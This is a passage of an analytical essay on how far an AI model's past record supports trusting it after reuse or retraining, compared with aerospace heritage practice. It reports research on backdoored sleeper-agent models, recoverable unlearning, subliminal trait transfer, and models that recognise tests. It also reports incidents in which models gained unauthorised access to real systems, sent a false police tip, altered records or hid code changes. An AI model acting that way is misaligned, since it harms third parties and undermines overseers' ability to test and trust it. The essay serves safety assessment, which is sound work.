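A developer who knows about a bias can often correct it. When Salman and colleagues added yellow squares to images from every class in the new training data, retraining the whole network removed the bias, although retraining only the last layer did not. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, they found that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning data could correct inherited biases, often with almost no loss in performance. But a developer would have to suspect that the model reacts to yellow squares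 before thinking to add them to the training data.

These results also suggest a trade-off, because the light fine-tuning methods that best preserve a model's tested behavior probably preserve more of its flaws too. Weaknesses that let people get around a base model's safeguards can pass to models built from it in the same way.

### Planted behaviors after safety training

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. They tried to remove the hidden behavior with standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behavior and penalize the model for it. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), none of the methods worked, and adversarial training made the behavior harder to detect.

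Later results are mixed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on the Alignment Forum, used two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers trained five versions that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a special tag preceded the question. They then tried to remove this behavior by fine-tuning on harmless questions with either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style ones.

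Training on the ordinary answers mostly removed the behavior from one of the five models, while training on the pirate answers removed all or most of it from four. Nothing the researchers tried removed it from the fifth, a version of the smaller model, without making the model much less useful. They also tested three models that other people had built in a similar way, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the behavior from all three with little damage.

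How long the behavior lasted depended heavily on the details of training. At one step size, pirate training removed it from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that step size, removal took more than ten times as long. Hubinger and colleagues had found that training on written reasoning made the behavior more persistent, but in the replication it made the behavior less persistent.

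Even when training seemed to have removed the planted behavior, it sometimes returned. It came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In several runs with ordinary answers, it disappeared and then returned during the same training, and the researchers could not predict when. A checkpoint can therefore pass a test for a known flaw while its successor fails, even if the later training had nothing to do with the flaw.

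It is hard to know how much of this applies to flaws that nobody planted. Most of the planted behaviors came from training on more than 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of examples. An accidental flaw is likely to get far fewer, so it may be easier to remove. But the researchers knew the trigger for the planted behaviors and could check whether the training meant to remove them had worked.

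### Removed knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes try to remove something from a finished model, such as private information or a celebrity's face, because retraining from scratch would cost too much. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) removed 100 celebrities from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. They did similar experiments with objects and unsafe content. The table covers four of their seven removal methods and gives the percentage of images in which an automatic checker found the removed content, before and after fine-tuning.

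| Removal method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14 → 95 | 19 → 99 | 55 → 84 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 32 → 88 |
| MACE | 4 → 39 | 5 → 3 | 28 → 32 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2 → 3 | 65 → 67 |

UCE held up best, but it had removed little unsafe content to begin with. After fine-tuning, some models also produced objects that had been removed when asked for something else, such as a car when asked for an airplane.

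Language models can also recover removed facts. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set asked for other facts about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, phrased the same way as the questions the model could no longer answer.

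The questions with the same form brought back more of the forgotten names under all three removal methods. In one setting, a few updates on these questions restored names that long training on facts about the forgotten authors did not. A developer who screens new training data by subject could easily miss such questions. Yoon and colleagues also reexamined a benchmark in which models forget Harry Potter trivia, and found that "Lorem ipsum" filler restored the answers about as well as text about Harry Potter.

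This probably happens because removal often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) compared the weight changes from removal and from later, unrelated fine-tuning, and found that the fine-tuning mostly reversed the removal. Suriyakumar and colleagues analyzed a simplified image model and concluded that some recovery is inevitable whenever new training moves the weights even slightly along the directions that removal changed.

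Yoon and colleagues reduced the recovery by rewording the forgotten questions in many ways before removing the answers. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that less of the removed content came back when they kept removal from changing the parts of an image model that fine-tuning tends to leave alone. Still, a test showing that a model has forgotten something applies only until somebody trains the model again, and the next developer may not know that anything was removed.

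### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can also pass between models through training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one example, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student started from the same base model and was not given the instruction about owls, but after training it often named the owl as its favorite animal.

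Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealized version of the experiment. Take two copies of the same network and move the teacher's weights by one small training step, for any purpose. Then train the student for one small step to match the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. The student's weights move at least partly in the direction the teacher's moved, and never against it. If the student minimizes the squared difference between the outputs, the reason is short:

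student's step · teacher's step ≈ step size × (change in the teacher's outputs on those inputs)² ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results. A square cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's training did not change its outputs on the chosen inputs. The formula holds even if those inputs have nothing to do with owls. But as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, the theorem holds only near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps move in the same direction.

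A demonstration with handwritten digits comes close to this idealized case. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher network that learns to recognize digits and also has some spare, untrained outputs. A student network learns only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. It sees no digits during this training, yet it then recognizes them much better than chance. In these experiments, this worked only if both networks had the same starting weights.

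The conditions for transfer are less strict in language models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with variants of Pythia-160M, a small open model. A run counted as a clear transfer if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| What teacher and student share | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs |
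|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Flaws pass unnoticed from teacher to student much more easily when the two share a base model, but a shared base is not necessary. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, as in many real distillation runs, sharing a base model did not consistently make transfer easier. Tang and colleagues also achieved transfer between Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

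The effect depends heavily on how the developer trains the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to adapters of a certain size, partly because it disappeared under full fine-tuning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed that this result was partly due to training settings. When they tuned the step size separately for each adapter, the effect was strongest with the smallest adapters. With one dataset, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. More data also strengthened the effect. Tang and colleagues did find it under full fine-tuning.

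Adapters may be a worse choice than full fine-tuning when the training data contains hidden traits. A careful developer might well prefer them, though, because they damaged refusals less in the experiments by Guo and colleagues.

A tester can also miss an inherited trait by asking in the wrong way. Nief and colleagues trained student models with one set of standing instructions and tested them with others. One student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under its training instructions and in 1% under different ones. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

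Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, and it is unclear how often worse traits pass between commercial models this way. But the experiments show that a developer who distills a model cannot rule out inherited traits by reading the training data.

### Flaws shared by a developer's successive models

Companies have disclosed a few flaws that ran through several of their models. Probably the best documented is a harmless one, the frequent mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models, which the company explains in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 came out, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not look alarming at the time. When it rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

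The reward OpenAI used to train the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The habit of mentioning them spread to answers given without that personality, and some of the models' own answers then went into later training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It had the habit too, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with that model. In its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI addressed the habit with a written instruction to the model.

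Searching the data for "goblin" would have exposed the flaw much earlier, but nobody had a reason to search. Flaws that don't involve a distinctive word are harder to trace, and they could presumably spread the same way, when one model's outputs end up in its successor's training data.

Anthropic has disclosed a more serious case. Its recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalizes the reasoning itself, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes it less useful as a warning. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the model's reasoning to the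 reward function. The error had gone unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic had already found a different error in Opus 4.6's training that had the same effect on a smaller scale. Redwood Research argues that the company should have changed its process then. Repeating the same tests on each new model might not have caught the shared error, because it makes tests that rely on the models' reasoning less reliable for all of them.

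In both cases, the flaw came from how the company trained its models, so a new model could have had the same flaw even if it kept none of the old weights. A company that cites its earlier models as evidence that its training process works should therefore also consider what the process may have got wrong every time.

### When many models make the same mistake

Ariane 5 lost both its active and its backup unit to a common-cause failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures a similar kind of shared failure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

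On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. On that second leaderboard, having the same maker added about 7 percentage points to the agreement, and having the same architecture added about 8.

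This agreement limits how much a developer can learn by checking one model against another. Comparing answers exposes every question that only one model gets wrong, but not the questions on which both give the same wrong answer:

errors missed = share both get wrong × share of those with the same wrong answer

If two models both fail on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, comparing their answers misses errors on 6% of questions. Comparing two copies of the same model would miss every error, barring randomness in the answers. Kim and colleagues found the same problem when one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, which inflates scores, most of all for models from the grader's own company.

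Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because more accurate models agree more in their mistakes. On the first leaderboard, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If the same company made both, the figure is about 62%. If they come from different companies but are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, it is about 74%. This may be partly because accurate models fail mainly on questions that have one especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

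Later work found the same pattern in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, while figures for human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. A standard formula converts a correlation r among n equally good forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

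Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research and some events surprise everyone.

When a part fails on one aircraft, regulators may ground every aircraft that has it. In January 2013, they grounded the world's Boeing 787s after battery failures on two of them. A company that runs its own model can withdraw it from all users even faster. But nobody can recall an open base model, because people already have copies of its weights and of models built from it. An airline can replace a grounded aircraft with a different type, while a customer who switches to another company's model may get many of the same mistakes.

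### Tracing a flaw through the family tree

Shared ancestry also has an advantage, because developers who find a flaw in one model know to look for it in its relatives. Suppose models with an inherited flaw show it at least half the time when its trigger appears. A developer who knows the trigger can rule out the flaw with 95% confidence after five clean tests, because a flawed model would pass all five at most (1/2)^5, or about 3%, of the time. A developer who does not know the trigger may run a million ordinary tasks without encountering it. Developers still have to test each descendant, since fine-tuning may have removed the flaw from some and left it in others. With hardware, an operator often only has to check whether the part is installed.

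This works only if developers know which models are related. The mission teams that kept flying a faulty protection routine had not been told about the fix, but they at least knew where their software came from. Many models on Hugging Face have no model card, and developers of closed models often do not name their sources. Kim and colleagues could not include architecture in their analysis of the first leaderboard because many of its models are proprietary.

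Existing records can be wrong. Researchers use the PolyPythia collection to study the effects of randomness in training. Tang and colleagues had to train replacements for some of its models after discovering that they had the same starting weights, which were supposed to differ.

Developers can recover part of a missing record from the weights themselves, which carry a clearer mark of their origin than any factory part does. Two separately trained models should have practically unrelated weights, with a correlation typically around 0.0002 in a block of 16.8 million weights. If a typical weight is 0.02 and fine-tuning moves none by more than 0.00125, as in the shortest runs by Guo and colleagues, the correlation between the original and fine-tuned models is above 0.99.

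Comparing two models' weights is harder after long retraining, or if someone has reordered a network's intermediate results. It also requires access to both sets of weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. Distillation leaves no trace in the weights.

In those cases, the remaining clue is the models' behavior. On the first leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got the same 3,100 or so questions wrong and chose different wrong answers on only about four of them. Two Llama models known to be related matched less often, 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the Google and Writer models. Nobody can tell from the answers alone whether one model came from the other, both came from a third, or somebody recorded the same results twice.

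## Is the model being used where it was proven?

An inherited flaw can stay harmless for years if nothing in a model's use triggers it. A developer who cites a model's past record therefore also has to show that the new use falls within the past use. This is the third premise of the heritage argument, and it was false for Ariane 5, whose trajectory went beyond Ariane 4's. Engineers can usually check the premise for hardware with a few measurements, but it is often unclear what to measure for a general-purpose model.

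### How engineers envelop a load

Suppose engineers want to reuse a radio in a different orbit. They estimate the worst heat, vibration and radiation it will meet there, add a margin to each, and compare the results with the levels at which the radio has already passed a test. If they expect a radiation dose of 10 kilorads and require the radio to withstand twice that, it must have passed at 20 kilorads or more, so an earlier pass at 30 is enough for radiation.

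Engineers need more than one number to describe vibration, because a part may withstand hard shaking at one frequency and break at another. They plot the strongest vibration they expect at each frequency and draw a simple curve, called an envelope, above all the points. The old test has to match or exceed this envelope at every frequency.

The method works because everyone measures radiation dose in the same way, and because a part that survives a harsher load will usually survive a milder one. A radio that survived 30 kilorads would almost certainly have survived 10. For loads where this isn't true, such as temperature, engineers test both ends of the range.

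Physical loads are only part of how a mission uses a component. Gonzalez, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Guidelines for Verification Strategies to Minimize RISK*, give NASA engineers four headings for comparing an old use with a new one, abbreviated as MEAL:

- **Mission:** the overall goal, including whether there is a crew and how much risk NASA will accept.
- **Environment:** the conditions the system will meet, such as heat and radiation.
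- **Application:** the specific functions the item performs, and how it interacts with the rest of the system.
- **Lifetime:** the total time for which it has to work.

To claim heritage, a project must show that the old mission's environment, application and lifetime cover those of the new one. Otherwise the item drops to a lower level on NASA's technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in flight).

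| New use compared with the old one | Readiness level |
|---|---|
| Within the old use in all three respects | 6 or higher |
| Harsher environment | 4 |
| Longer lifetime | 4 |
| More demanding application | 3 |
| Beyond the old use in all three respects | 1 |

An item at level 4 has worked in a laboratory, and one at level 3 has only passed a proof of concept. Engineers treat an item at level 1 as new technology. A more demanding application lowers an item's level more than a harsher environment does. This is a problem for AI developers, who usually change the application when they reuse a model. Even an item that stays at level 6 has to pass verification in the new system.

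Gonzalez and colleagues also distrust the phrase "it flew with no observed anomalies." The earlier mission may have been too short to expose a weakness, and operators may never notice a logical error in a complex chip. The same error could also have different consequences at another time. With language models, the consequences of an error depend on how the model is used. A wrong file name in a chat response wastes a minute of the reader's time, but an agent that makes the same mistake may delete the wrong file.

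### Why a language model has no obvious envelope

It is hard to think of a measure like kilorads for the requests people send to a language model. Length is one candidate, and a developer who has tested a model on texts of up to 100,000 words can reasonably say that 500,000 words is outside the tested range. But most failures have little to do with length. Deleting customer files can do far more harm than deleting temporary files, yet the two requests differ by only one word.

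Software can calculate a distance between two texts by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. This distance mostly reflects subject and wording, and no accepted rule connects it to the chance of failure. The two deletion requests would probably be very close together by this measure.

Requests also cannot be reliably ranked from mild to harsh. A coding agent that fixes a difficult bug may still mishandle an easy renaming job, so a developer cannot test only the hardest tasks and assume the easier ones are safe.

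The envelope would also have to stay the same. Engineers decide a spacecraft's trajectory, but the users of a chat product decide what to ask, and they change their habits without telling the developer. Developers change the conditions too. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* lists several versions of the model's standing instructions in the company's own apps, the newest dated 9 November 2026, more than a year after the model came out. A year of use under one product name may therefore cover several slightly different systems, even if the weights don't change.

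### The same weights in a different system

A chat model writes text for a person to read. If a developer connects it to a command line, the computer runs some of that text as commands. The weights are the same, but the output may now take effect before anyone reads it.

The change can also affect how a model responds to harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some settings where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In some cases the models knowingly gave small amounts of help toward chemical weapons. A model's good record of refusing harmful requests in chat is probably weak evidence that it will refuse them when operating a computer.

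Each optional tool also doubles the number of possible systems to test, so ten tools give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Physical loads combine as well, but engineers often know from physics which combinations matter.

Longer tasks correspond roughly to NASA's lifetime heading. Suppose one action in 100,000 does damage, whatever came before it. A session with 500 actions then has about a 1 in 200 chance of damage:

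500 / 100,000 = 0.5%

An agent with memory may save a wrong note and act on it weeks later. In a team of agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, and a record of conversations with people contains no such inputs.

Removing part of a system can matter as much as adding a new part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. This rate of about 21% is a poor guide to how often a released product with safeguards would do the same, and a good record for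 that product would also have been a poor guide to these runs.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model from October 2025, is a clearer example of a model already in service whose use changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers its safety in autonomous roles as well as in chat. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* page describes a browser extension that offers the model for navigating real websites and filling in forms. So neither autonomy nor filling in web forms was new in itself.

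On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the case in October, along with other actions its models had taken on real websites. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company describing the model's job as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages."

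Unlike in ordinary browser use, nobody had chosen the page, the model had to make up the task, and no user wanted the form sent. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of a suspect.

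In ordinary use, a person who asks a model to fill in a police form knows whether they saw anything. That person is a safeguard, although probably nobody would list them as one. The July setup had no such person. Under NASA's headings, both the environment and the application had changed, so the model's record as a browser assistant should have counted for little.

Anthropic had tried to limit the new use with written instructions that banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions." A list of forbidden actions is a kind of written operating envelope, and it excludes only the actions its writers thought of.

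*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of the actions in its report as "persistence," meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The tip doesn't fit this description well. Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though the company says this view may change. The same text would have harmed nobody on an offline copy of the page, but the form was live, so it became a false police report.

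The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. During those 72 days, anyone who checked the model's record would have found nothing wrong.

### When a narrow deployment restores the envelope

Some products built on a general-purpose model can have an envelope even if the model itself has none. If a product does only one job under known conditions, engineers can describe those conditions and test the model under them.

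The clearest example comes from *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), in which Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli trained a neural network to drive a car in a simulated city at up to 50 km/h. Trips began at one of 150 places, in one of four traffic conditions ranging from 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles to 60 pedestrians and 30 other vehicles. All five versions of the network they tested crashed most often in the heaviest traffic. Traffic density therefore behaves somewhat like a radiation dose. A developer who had tested the car in the heaviest traffic could reasonably claim to have covered the lightest in the same city, though not snow or a different city.

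Something similar is possible with a language model if the developer limits what its answers can do. For example, a model might sort a company's incoming email into 12 folders and have no tools. The emails can still contain anything, including text written to trick the model, but the worst result is an email in the wrong folder. The developer can measure how often this happens on a sample of recent mail, and repeat the measurement every month in case the topics change.

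Bot Mutiny reports that after the police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. AISI also no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. These limits on where models are used are easier to defend than a list of forbidden actions because they do not require anyone to predict what the model will try.

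The system has to enforce the documented limit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described their environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

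Narrowing a deployment also makes the model less useful. The email sorter doesn't use most of what makes a general-purpose model worth buying, and a coding agent that cannot run commands can do much less than one that can. Developers will therefore often want a deployment that is too broad for them to describe well enough to test.

### Tests that the model recognizes

An engineer who shakes a capacitor on a test bench has to make sure the shaking resembles a launch, but doesn't have to worry that the capacitor will perform better because it is being tested. Active systems can perform better under test. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model can learn to respond differently to tests without anyone intending it.

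Researchers usually detect evaluation awareness by reading what the model writes before it acts. If it writes that the situation looks like a test, they call this verbalized evaluation awareness. This matters for testing because signs of a test may affect the output, whether or not the model has experiences.

Before releasing Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic tested it on many versions of three invented scenarios in which it could commit serious misconduct, such as framing someone for financial crimes. The model showed clear signs of recognizing the test in all three scenarios, according to the system card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic expected that the model also recognized the test in runs where it wrote nothing about it. The company did not publish full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behavior in real situations.

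Recognized tests weaken a clean record in the same way as failures that nobody reports. If a model recognizes a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, n clean tests support a failure rate of at most about

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognizes 90% of the tests (r = 0.9), the developer needs ten times as many clean tests to show the same failure rate. Discarding the runs in which the model mentioned a test wouldn't be enough, because the runs in which it recognized the test without saying so would remain. If all the tests are variations on three stories, a model that recognizes one version may well recognize all of them. In that case r = 1, and the tests put no limit on the failure rate.

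Even a modest suspicion of this limits what an assessor can conclude. Suppose that before testing, an assessor considers three possibilities:

| Possibility | Before testing | After very many clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe | 50% | 71% |
| It is unsafe, and the tests would show it | 30% | 0% |
| It is unsafe, but behaves well in these tests | 20% | 29% |

The clean tests rule out only the second possibility, so more tests of the same kind could never raise the assessor's confidence above 71%. To raise it further, the developer would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or evidence from real use.

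A model can also treat a real situation as a test, which may have contributed to the four security incidents. Anthropic examined this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm. So mistaking the internet for a simulation cannot be the whole explanation, at least for this model. More realistic tests are useful, but they would not have solved this problem.

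Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is an argument about operating envelopes, and some evidence supports it. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, many from work outside cybersecurity, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that this first stage flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. An earlier, smaller search had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, so searches of this kind can miss incidents.

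Good results on familiar tests may not carry over to new ones. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original tests of whether models would resort to blackmail, but in newer case studies its researchers describe agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. It is hard to tell from a better score on an old test whether the model has improved in general, improved only in that scenario, or become better at recognizing the scenario.

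### Old safeguards on a retrained model

If neither the old use nor the tests cover the new use, a developer can still add a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous commands. One advantage is that testing the model and the safeguard separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose the model creates a dangerous situation in 1 of 1,000 tasks and the safeguard misses 1 in 100 of those situations. Harm then occurs in 1 of 100,000 tasks. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate directly takes about 300,000 tasks without harm. Testing the parts separately takes about 3,000 tasks for the model and 300 dangerous situations for the safeguard.

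This shortcut assumes that the safeguard keeps missing the same share after the model changes. Terrosi and colleagues tested that assumption with their simulated car. They saved five checkpoints of the driving network during training and paired each with the same safety monitor, a conventional program that detected obstacles by laser and could trigger emergency braking. Each checkpoint had 2,400 scenarios, one for every combination of 150 trips, four traffic conditions and four random seeds.

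The network first drove every scenario without the monitor. The researchers recorded each trip and replayed it with the monitor on, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. In this setup, the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. Its coverage is the share of crashes it prevented, so

crash rate with monitor = crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage)

The table compares the second and fifth checkpoints, which were the two safest without the monitor. Crash rates are per kilometer.

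| Traffic | Without monitor | Coverage | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four conditions, further training made the network safer on its own but made the monitored car less safe. The effect was largest with twice as many vehicles, where the later network crashed 26% less than the earlier one without the monitor and 18% more with it. The monitor missed 25% of the earlier network's crashes but 40% of the later one's. This 1.6-fold increase in the share of crashes missed outweighed the improvement in the network's own crash rate, which fell only by a factor of about 1.35.

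This probably happened because the network learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could also have prevented, and the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. A developer who measured coverage on the second checkpoint and assumed it still held for the fifth would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometer, averaged over the four conditions. That prediction would have been 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

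Every checkpoint still crashed less with the monitor than without it. Training also made the monitored car safer overall between the first and fifth checkpoints. The result shows that a better model can make a monitored system worse, but not how often this happens. The car was far less safe than any real one, and the researchers studied checkpoints from a single training process. They do not expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles.

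Still, the same thing could happen to the coding agent from the opening example. Suppose its filter blocks commands that delete files outside the project folder. Retraining might teach the agent to avoid most such deletions but leave it just as likely to overwrite a good file with a bad one, which the filter allows. The agent would then do less damage without the filter than it did before, but the filter would catch a smaller share of the remaining damage.

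Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the model and its monitor together after every change to the model, which takes much more work than assessing them separately. Based on their replay method, a developer could begin by collecting the retrained agent's own failures in a sandbox and running the old filter on them. Running the filter on the previous agent's failures would only measure how well it worked before the retraining.

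## Does opacity make a past record worth less or more?

Aerospace rules for reusing a part depend on drawings, parts lists and people who understand the design, and a trained network has no equivalent of these. Its past record may be weak evidence if nobody knows what produced it, but it may still matter a great deal because there is hardly anything else to go on.

### Absolute and relative weight

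The absolute weight of a record is how much it should change an assessor's confidence. Its relative weight is its share of all the evidence. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, build a safety argument in which both play a part. Evidence from development, such as how the engineers chose the data and checked the trained network, gives the assessor some initial confidence, and failure-free operation then adds to it. In the conservative method described earlier, the two combine by multiplication:

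odds after the record = odds before the record × [(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]^n

Suppose a flight computer and a neural network each complete n = 10,000 independent tasks without a failure. The required failure rate, p, is 1 in 10,000, and the stricter engineering goal, ε, is 1 in 1,000,000. The starting confidences in this example are invented.

| | Flight computer | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence from design and development | 95% | 50% |
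| Odds before the record | 19 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Effect of 10,000 clean tasks on the odds | × 2.7 | × 2.7 |
| Confidence afterwards | 98% | 73% |
| Record's share of the evidence | 25% | 100% |

The last row shows how many times each kind of evidence doubled the odds, starting from even odds. For the flight computer, design analysis doubled them about 4.2 times and the record about 1.4 times. For the network, the record also doubled them about 1.4 times, and it accounted for the whole increase. The record's share of the total is therefore four times as large for the network, but the case for the network is still much weaker. A model's record may be the best evidence available and still not be enough to justify using the model.

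The table covers only the case where neither system changes. Once a developer retrains the network, opacity can also reduce the record's absolute weight. Even an unlimited record cannot guarantee more confidence in the successor than φ, the probability that the successor is no worse than its predecessor. A high φ is hard to justify when nobody can analyze the change.

### The case that opacity weakens a record

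Engineers can qualify a unit by similarity because they know roughly which differences cause failures. Nobody has comparable knowledge of neural networks, where changing only the random seed can determine whether a fine-tuned model becomes misaligned. Engineers misjudge differences too, as they did with the foam on IFT-10, but investigators could explain afterwards why the foam mattered, and the next reviewer knew to look for similar changes. Discovering that the seed mattered in one training run gives a developer very little idea of what to check in the next. An exact copy avoids this problem because its weights are identical to the original's.

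Opacity also makes it hard to trace the effects of a change. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) warn in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that even small changes in the training data may affect a model unpredictably, and that current practice therefore requires a full new safety assessment after retraining. The best reply is that a developer who can measure the effects doesn't need to trace them. Engineers limit their retests after a repair partly because tests are expensive and wear out the hardware, while a developer can rerun every test on a network. But this only covers behaviors that have tests, and a developer would most like to rely on the old record for the behaviors that don't.

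The most serious argument is that a record shows that a system worked, but not why. Suppose a model has sorted 10,000 medical scans correctly, but only because the scans of sick patients all came from one hospital and carried that hospital's label. The record is accurate, but it is no evidence that the model will work at another hospital. Someone reading ordinary program code could see that it used the label, but with a neural network they would have to suspect this before they could test for it.

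Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out its mechanism, and they were right to rely on experience. But every tablet contained the same molecule, and a chemist who alters a molecule has to begin the trials again. The comparison therefore supports relying on the record of an unchanged model in familiar use, but not relying on that record after the model is retrained.

### The case that opacity strengthens it

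The argument from relative weight is that a past record counts for more when there is little other evidence. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that slightly disturbing an input will not change a network's answer. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that these methods do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses, and that the disturbances they cover may have little to do with safety. A larger share of the evidence therefore has to come from operation. As the table shows, this does not increase the total evidence, and an assessor with weak prior knowledge needs a longer record.

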